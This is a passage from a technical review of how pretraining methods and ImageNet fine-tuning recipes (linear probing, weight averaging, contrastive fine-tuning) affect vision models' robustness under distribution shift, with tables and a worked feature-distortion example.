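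On this evidence, no kind of pretraining clearly produces the most interpretable features. CLIP has features that are easy to name, but many of its directions mix several concepts. Thasarathan's separate autoencoders explained about 80% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, compared with 70% for SigLIP and the supervised network, but an accurate reconstruction may still consist of features that nobody can name. Klotz and colleagues tested a large CLIP network and a small DINOv2 one, so differences between the two may come from their size rather than pretraining.

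### Supervised training and the missing masked networks

Supervised networks do not end up with one feature per class. For *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a very small vision transformer on ImageNet labels and applied sparse autoencoders at many points during training. The share of traced features that belonged mainly to one class rose from 8% in the first pass through the data to 33% in the 300th and last. Another 3% of the features from the last pass belonged to a group of related classes, and almost two thirds were still active across less closely related classes. The autoencoder's size could explain part of this overlap, since it had 960 units for 1,000 classes.

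Features also moved between layers, mostly towards earlier ones and mostly early in training. Comparing the same layer of two networks, as Stevens and colleagues did with layer 11 of CLIP and DINOv2, can therefore miss a feature that one network represents in a different layer.

Järve and colleagues name MAE as a next candidate for their method. The other comparisons of concepts and sparse features described here do not include MAE or BEiT, and DINOv2 is only partly a masked method. Concept probing may also put MAE at a disadvantage, because its features are hard to use linearly. A test for one concept along one direction could find few concepts in the pretrained network and many more after fine-tuning, even if most of the information was there from the start.

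## What fine-tuning on ImageNet keeps and what it changes

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained features and can change them, and even a new linear classifier can use them differently. In 2021 tests by Radford and colleagues, a linear probe removed most of CLIP's effective robustness while leaving the image encoder unchanged. The probe raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's, but lowered it on sets with larger shifts. The loss was smallest on ImageNet-A, at 1.9 points, and largest on ImageNet-R, at 4.7 points, with sketches and ObjectNet in between. Probes trained on only a few images per class kept more of the effective robustness, which faded as more training images raised ImageNet accuracy.

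Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, compared the zero-shot classifier and the linear probe with a fully fine-tuned version of the same CLIP model, a ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels:

| Classifier | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 69.1% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
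| linear probe | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 58.7% | 67.2% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 68.6% |

Fitting a linear classifier to ImageNet lowered average accuracy under distribution shift by 0.8 points. Training the encoder as well lowered it by another 4.0 points and raised ImageNet accuracy by only 1.0 point.

Effective robustness gives a different picture of the two steps. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted this baseline to ordinary ImageNet classifiers:

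$$\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{V2}}) = 0.9225\,\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}) - 0.4896$$

From the ImageNet accuracies in the table, the formula predicts ImageNet-V2 accuracies of 64.7% for the zero-shot classifier, 75.5% for the linear probe and 76.9% for the fine-tuned model. The zero-shot classifier scores 5.8 points above its prediction, the probe 0.3 points above and the fine-tuned model 0.1 points below. On this test set, training a linear probe is enough to remove almost all of the effective robustness, even though it raises raw accuracy.

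### Robustness in the course of fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. They mostly used BiT models, which are ResNets that Google pretrained with labels on ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-21K or JFT-300M. When they fine-tuned the JFT models on ImageNet, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 rose to a peak, then disappeared by the end of training. Networks that started from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point. The pattern held across different learning rates and losses, and whether they trained all the weights or only the last layer.

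In experiments with CIFAR-10 as the final task, the peak was higher after pretraining on JFT or ImageNet-21K than after pretraining on ImageNet-1K, and higher for larger networks. Adding a round of training on ImageNet-1K between ImageNet-21K and CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about a point. A released checkpoint already fine-tuned on ImageNet may therefore be a less robust starting point than the original pretrained weights.

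Andreassen and colleagues also built a zero-shot classifier from a JFT model by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's. It had about the same effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 as zero-shot CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. The surveys of released models included no network trained on a very large labeled collection and tested without ImageNet training. The JFT classifier's result supports Fang and colleagues' view that captions and the contrastive loss are not necessary for CLIP's effective robustness. It also suggests that part of the advantage comes from not training on ImageNet, though a match on one mild shift is little evidence about performance on sketches.

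At its peak, the best JFT model also made different mistakes from ordinary classifiers. Every model in the comparison group misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet test images, but the JFT model got 10% of these right and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. Andreassen and colleagues found no common pattern in the 237 images the JFT model got right, so the result does not show which visual cues the model used.

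They then tried to preserve the robustness, which might have declined because the network was losing its ability to do its original task. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% on ImageNet while it learned CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet photographs into the fine-tuning data kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but the network was no more robust at the end. Evidently, a network can stay fairly accurate on its pretraining task and still lose its effective robustness on the new one. Keeping the original ImageNet classes as outputs did not preserve the robustness either, nor did changing the order of easy and difficult images.

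### Why some fine-tuned models remain robust

Crabbé and colleagues found 8 points of effective robustness in a fine-tuned CLIP ResNet-50, and 14 and 21 points in two fine-tuned CoCa models. They averaged over five shifted test sets, most of which differ from ImageNet much more than ImageNet-V2 does. This may explain why they still found effective robustness when it disappeared on ImageNet-V2. Andreassen and colleagues saw the same dependence on the test set in a single model, their largest JFT network, which after fine-tuning had no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 but still had some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

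Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, provide a more recent example. They trained linear classifiers on three frozen encoders:

| Frozen encoder | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2% | 75.0% | 62.2% | 75.2% | 58.2% |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 70.2% | 53.5% | 57.5% | 42.1% |
| ResNet, trained only on ImageNet | 80.1% | 68.6% | 28.8% | 27.3% | 5.0% |

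The CLIP and ResNet probes have almost the same ImageNet accuracy and differ by only 1.6 points on ImageNet-V2, but CLIP's probe recognizes nearly twice as many sketches. DINOv2, which was pretrained without captions, does even better. The linear-probed classifiers therefore keep much of what these encoders learned about drawings during pretraining. The gap on ImageNet-A is less informative, since its images were selected for being misclassified by a ResNet, and the encoders differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining.

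Accuracy also depends on how the features reach the classifier. When Olson and colleagues put a sparse autoencoder between DINOv2 and the linear layer, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on ImageNet-A and fell by 8.8 points on ImageNet-R.

The baseline is another source of disagreement. Few networks trained on ImageNet-1K alone are as accurate as a fine-tuned CLIP model, so the fitted line is least certain at the accuracies where researchers use it to judge these models. An average over several test sets also needs a different baseline from the one used for ImageNet-V2 alone. If one paper reports an effective robustness of 8 points and another reports zero, both may be correct.

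The fine-tuning recipe can matter just as much. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 for ten epochs at two learning rates, 0.00003 and 0.000003. ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but accuracy under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points. Developers usually choose the learning rate by ImageNet accuracy, which would barely distinguish the two. Most released models were fine-tuned with different recipes, so comparisons between their pretraining methods are unreliable.

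### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain why training the encoder can do more harm under shift than training only the linear layer. A network with two inputs is enough to show the mechanism. Let its prediction be

$$\hat{y}=v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the weights of the feature extractor and $v$ is the weight of the linear layer. The correct answer is $x_1+x_2$. Pretraining has already found ideal features, with $b_1=b_2=1$, and the new linear layer starts at $v=0$. In the fine-tuning data, $x_2$ is always zero and the average of $x_1^2$ is 1, so the squared error is $(vb_1-1)^2$. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

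$$\frac{dv}{dt}=-2(vb_1-1)\,b_1,\qquad \frac{db_1}{dt}=-2(vb_1-1)\,v,\qquad \frac{db_2}{dt}=0$$

The weight $b_2$ never changes because its input is always zero. The other two rates imply that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(b_1^2-v^2\right)=2b_1\frac{db_1}{dt}-2v\frac{dv}{dt}=0$$

so $b_1^2-v^2$ keeps its initial value of 1. Training stops when the error reaches zero, at $vb_1=1$. Substituting $v=1/b_1$ gives $b_1^2-1/b_1^2=1$, whose solution is $b_1=1.272$, and therefore $v=0.786$.

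The fine-tuned network fits every training example exactly, but for the input $(0,1)$ it predicts $vb_2=0.786$ instead of 1. Training increased $b_1$, which lowered the $v$ needed to fit the data, but left $b_2$ unchanged, so the two features no longer match. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Early stopping does not help here, because $v$ rises from zero towards 0.786 and never gets closer to 1 than that.

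A linear probe keeps $b_1=b_2=1$ and learns $v=1$, which is correct for every input. If fine-tuning starts from this probe, the error is already zero, so the weights do not change. A nearly correct linear layer also reduces the damage. Starting from $v=0.9$, the same calculation ends at $v=0.954$, which cuts the error at $(0,1)$ from 0.214 to 0.046. This matters for CLIP because its text encoder can supply the initial linear layer.

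Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. When the pretrained features are nearly perfect and the shifted data vary in directions that the training data lack, fine-tuning has a much larger error under shift than linear probing, at every stage of training. On ordinary test data, fine-tuning does better if the features are imperfect because, unlike linear probing, it can correct them.

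They tested the prediction with ten distribution shifts. Four of these used ImageNet as the training data and a CLIP ViT-B/16, and the others used pretrained ResNet-50s on smaller tasks:

| Method | Ordinary test images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning from a random linear layer | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

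Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, whose images are close to the training data because both datasets closely replicate the original test sets. On ImageNet-R the CLIP probe scored 70.6%, compared with 52.4% after fine-tuning. Stopping fine-tuning early, at the point that gave the best results on the shifted test images, closed only part of the average gap.

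Measurements inside the network support the explanation less clearly. In a task with 17 groups of animals, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of animal by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of new kinds by 0.0167, a small difference in the predicted direction. Probing before fine-tuning reduced both distances to about 0.001, which shows that the initial linear layer strongly affects how far the features move.

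A linear probe's features are fixed, so feature distortion also doesn't explain its loss of effective robustness. That loss must come from how the probe weights the features. Training on ImageNet photographs favors any cue that predicts the class there, including cues that fail on drawings. The feature-distortion theory applies to the further drop when the encoder is trained too.

### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

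Wortsman and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by combining the zero-shot model with its fine-tuned version. Let $\theta_0$ be all the weights of the zero-shot model, including a linear layer made from the text embeddings, and $\theta_1$ the weights after fine-tuning. They use

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the zero-shot model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the fine-tuned one. If a weight is 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.26 afterwards, $\alpha=0.5$ sets it to 0.23. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than the original.

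For the ViT-L/14, the averaged network with $\alpha=0.5$ scored 86.8% on ImageNet and a mean of 76.9% under distribution shift, both higher than the scores of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. On ImageNet-V2 it scored 79.5%, 1.8 points above Andreassen's baseline. Averaging therefore restored only part of the original effective robustness on this test, although it gave the highest accuracy.

In the simplest case, only the linear layer has changed, and averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two classifiers' class scores. If the zero-shot classifier scores "dog" 3 points above "cat" for a drawing of a dog, and the linear probe scores "cat" 1 point above "dog", the averaged classifier scores "dog" 1 point higher. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot classifier usually had the larger margin on shifted images and the probe usually had it on ImageNet, so the average tends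 to follow whichever classifier is more accurate on that kind of image. Averaging the zero-shot and probed linear layers, with the same encoder throughout, raised mean accuracy under shift to 75.9%.

It is more surprising that interpolating the weights of all the layers works, because a deep network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random initializations usually produces a network no more accurate than chance. A pretrained model and its fine-tuned copy are evidently similar enough for interpolation to work, but Wortsman and colleagues do not establish why.

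The method also works without captions, on a ViT-H/14 pretrained with labels on JFT-300M, again by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's. With $\alpha=0.8$, average accuracy under shift was 2.2 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, and ImageNet accuracy stayed within 0.2 points.

Averaging puts the original weights back, so the recovery does not show that the fine-tuned network still had the lost information. Other evidence suggests that at least some of it survives. Hwang and colleagues, whose own experiments concern small datasets, describe a 2024 study by Mai and colleagues in which fine-tuning covered only some of the classes. Accuracy fell on the missing classes, mainly because their scores were too low relative to the others. Correcting the scores recovered much of the accuracy without retraining the features. A drop in accuracy can therefore overstate how much the features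 have changed. Similarly, fading outlier features or a lower concept count do not necessarily mean that the network has lost the underlying information.

### Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss

Ordinary fine-tuning replaces CLIP's contrastive loss with cross-entropy over the classes. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, kept the contrastive loss. They turned each ImageNet label into a sentence such as "a photo of a payphone" and continued to train both encoders to match images with sentences. The fine-tuned model classifies images the same way zero-shot CLIP does.

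They compared this method with the others on a CLIP ViT-B/16. The last two columns show the results after averaging the weights with the zero-shot model, with $\alpha$ chosen by ImageNet accuracy:

| Method | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | ImageNet, averaged weights | Five shifts, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero-shot | 68.3% | 58.7% | – | – |
| linear probing | 79.9% | 57.2% | 80.0% | 58.3% |
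| fine-tuning | 81.4% | 54.8% | 82.5% | 61.3% |
| linear probing, then fine-tuning | 81.8% | 60.5% | 82.1% | 61.8% |
| contrastive fine-tuning | 82.6% | 60.2% | 82.9% | 63.2% |

Contrastive fine-tuning has the highest ImageNet accuracy, but under distribution shift it is no better than probing first unless the weights are averaged. Averaging also improves ordinary fine-tuning by 6.5 points, more than the difference between any two fine-tuning losses or schedules after averaging. Even though ordinary fine-tuning in this table started from CLIP's text embeddings instead of a random linear layer, probing first still gave 5.7 points more under shift.

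Goyal and colleagues separately tested some of the differences between the contrastive method and ordinary fine-tuning. Training both encoders with cross-entropy was clearly worse than training them with the contrastive loss. Freezing the text encoder also reduced accuracy. Using one sentence template instead of 80 made no difference to the fine-tuned model before averaging.

A batch often contains several images of the same class, and the contrastive loss then treats the correct sentence for one image as a wrong answer for another. Removing these false errors lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a medical task with only two classes, although it should have helped. Goyal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works best when it matches pretraining exactly, though they have no theory of why.

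These results make it harder to compare pretraining losses. Two classifiers built from the same pretrained CLIP encoder and fine-tuned on the same ImageNet images can differ by more than 5 points under distribution shift because of the fine-tuning loss or schedule.

### Small datasets after large-scale pretraining

ImageNet has over a million training images, but developers often fine-tune on far fewer. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, introduced a test for this situation called ImageNet-RIB, the Robustness Inheritance Benchmark. It uses eight variants of ImageNet: V2, A, R, Sketch, ObjectNet, cartoons, drawings and corrupted photographs. The researchers fine-tune a model on one of the eight and measure the change in accuracy on the other seven. If $A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}$ is the accuracy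 on dataset $j$ before this step and $A_i^{(j)}$ the accuracy after fine-tuning on dataset $i$, then

$$\text{RI}_i=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)}-A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\right)$$

and the benchmark score is the mean of the eight values. In the main experiment, every model had already learned the 1,000 classes from ImageNet-1K. These are the results for a ViT-B/16, where AugReg is a recipe of stronger augmentation and regularization:

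| First pretraining dataset | Average before | Average after fine-tuning | Change | Change with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, AugReg | 42.7% | 44.0% | +1.3 | +3.6 |
| ImageNet-21K | 50.1% | 50.0% | −0.1 | +2.5 |
| ImageNet-21K, AugReg | 57.8% | 52.3% | −5.5 | +1.7 |
| OpenAI's pairs, CLIP | 60.6% | 22.6% | −38.0 | −18.1 |
| LAION-2B, CLIP | 61.5% | 23.4% | −38.1 | −21.6 |

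The two CLIP models have the highest accuracy before fine-tuning and the lowest after it. Linear probing changed their scores by only 2 points, so the drop comes from training the encoder. Unusual image styles do not explain the drop, because it also occurred when Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet's own validation photographs. The LAION-2B model's accuracy on sketches fell from 55.4% to 23.4%, while the accuracy of the ImageNet-21K model with AugReg fell from 43.2% to 39.4%.

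The number of fine-tuning images has a large effect on accuracy. The researchers used small samples of ImageNet's training set to fine-tune a LAION-2B CLIP model that had not yet trained on ImageNet. With few images per class, even its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell well below the zero-shot level. The larger number of images is one reason ordinary fine-tuning on all of ImageNet, as in Wortsman's experiments, lowers CLIP's accuracy under distribution shift by only a few points.

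The optimizer matters even more. When Hwang and colleagues switched from stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 to AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. The two CLIP models still came last by the benchmark's measure, but the LAION-2B model ended at about 57%. The ImageNet-1K model starts at 43% and would have to gain 14 points to match it. The claim that larger pretraining datasets lead to worse classifiers therefore holds for particular training settings. It is better supported that CLIP models can lose much more than supervised ones when the settings are unsuitable.

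Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 CLIP models pretrained on LAION collections of different sizes, using text embeddings as the classifier, to separate the effect of dataset size from that of the CLIP loss. The model pretrained on 100 million pairs lost 7.3 points, compared with 23.8 for the model pretrained on 400 million and 33.0 for the one pretrained on two billion. After fine-tuning, the model from the smallest collection was the best, averaging about 31% compared with 16% for the model from the largest.

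Their similar comparison of ResNet-50s is less convincing. The CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M lost only 2.6 points, while OpenAI's lost 24.1, but the YFCC model started at 15.3%, so it had little to lose. Both models ended at about 12.7%. SigLIP 2 also lost 25.7 points with the standard settings, so newer image-text pretraining has not removed the problem.

The internal cause is still unknown. CKA showed the largest changes in the CLIP models, including in early layers, with a particularly large change in one fully connected layer of the sixth block. Freezing that layer during fine-tuning increased the loss to 50.1 points, so the change in that layer does not cause the collapse by itself.

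### Which failures pretraining can repair

The remedies described so far preserve what the pretrained network already does well. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes two reasons a classifier may fail on shifted images. It may extrapolate poorly to images unlike those in its training set, or it may have learned a bias from that set, such as relying on a background that predicts the class. Based on theory and experiments, the paper offers a rule of thumb that pretraining can help with poor extrapolation but not with dataset bias.

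Two simple examples show why these cases differ. In the feature-distortion example, $x_2$ does not vary in the fine-tuning data, so the pretrained weight $b_2$ determines how the network responds to it. In the earlier cat and elephant example, texture is a reliable cue in the training images, so cross-entropy favours a large texture weight whatever the classifier's initial weights. Even if pretraining provides an excellent shape feature, long enough training on those images will make the classifier use texture.

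This distinction fits much of the evidence on ImageNet classifiers. Large pretraining datasets help with sketches and other renditions, which are rare in ImageNet, and part of the benefit survives fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models in Hesse's survey differ much less in their dependence on backgrounds, which they could all learn from the same ImageNet photographs. The distinction is only a rule of thumb, because a real shift usually involves both problems. A sketch, for example, is an unfamiliar kind of image and also lacks the colours and textures that a classifier has learned to rely on.

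Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that methods that prevent a classifier from using biased cues add to the benefit of pretraining, because they address a different failure. They also conclude that fine-tuning a pretrained model on a very small dataset without the bias can give a more robust classifier than fine-tuning on a large, diverse dataset with it. The small dataset need not be diverse, because pretraining lets the model extrapolate.

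That advice does not contradict ImageNet-RIB, where small datasets did great damage. ImageNet-RIB measures how much accuracy a model loses on other kinds of images, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues compare a small unbiased dataset with a large biased one. Someone who follows their advice with a CLIP model would still need a gentle training recipe.

### Applying the remedies to masked networks

Most of these remedies need a pretrained model that can already classify. MAE and BEiT have no text encoder, so they have no zero-shot model to average with and cannot use CLIP's contrastive loss. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes using the linear-probed model in the average when a network has no zero-shot classifier. The same could be done with MAE, but its linear probe would be much less useful than CLIP's because it is much less accurate than the fine-tuned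 model.

Probing before fine-tuning may also help MAE less, because the theory assumes that a linear layer on the pretrained features is already close to a good solution. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning could beat linear probing under distribution shift with weaker features from an older version of the contrastive method MoCo. MAE's features are also weak under a linear probe, so changing them may help more than it hurts.

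The differences that Park and colleagues found between SimMIM, a masked network, and MoCo v3, a contrastive one, shrank after fine-tuning but did not disappear. The results with CLIP suggest that the fine-tuning recipe could change how much of such a difference remains. Testing this would require fine-tuning masked, supervised and image-text networks pretrained on the same images, using several learning rates and initial linear layers, then measuring each network's use of shape, texture and background separately.
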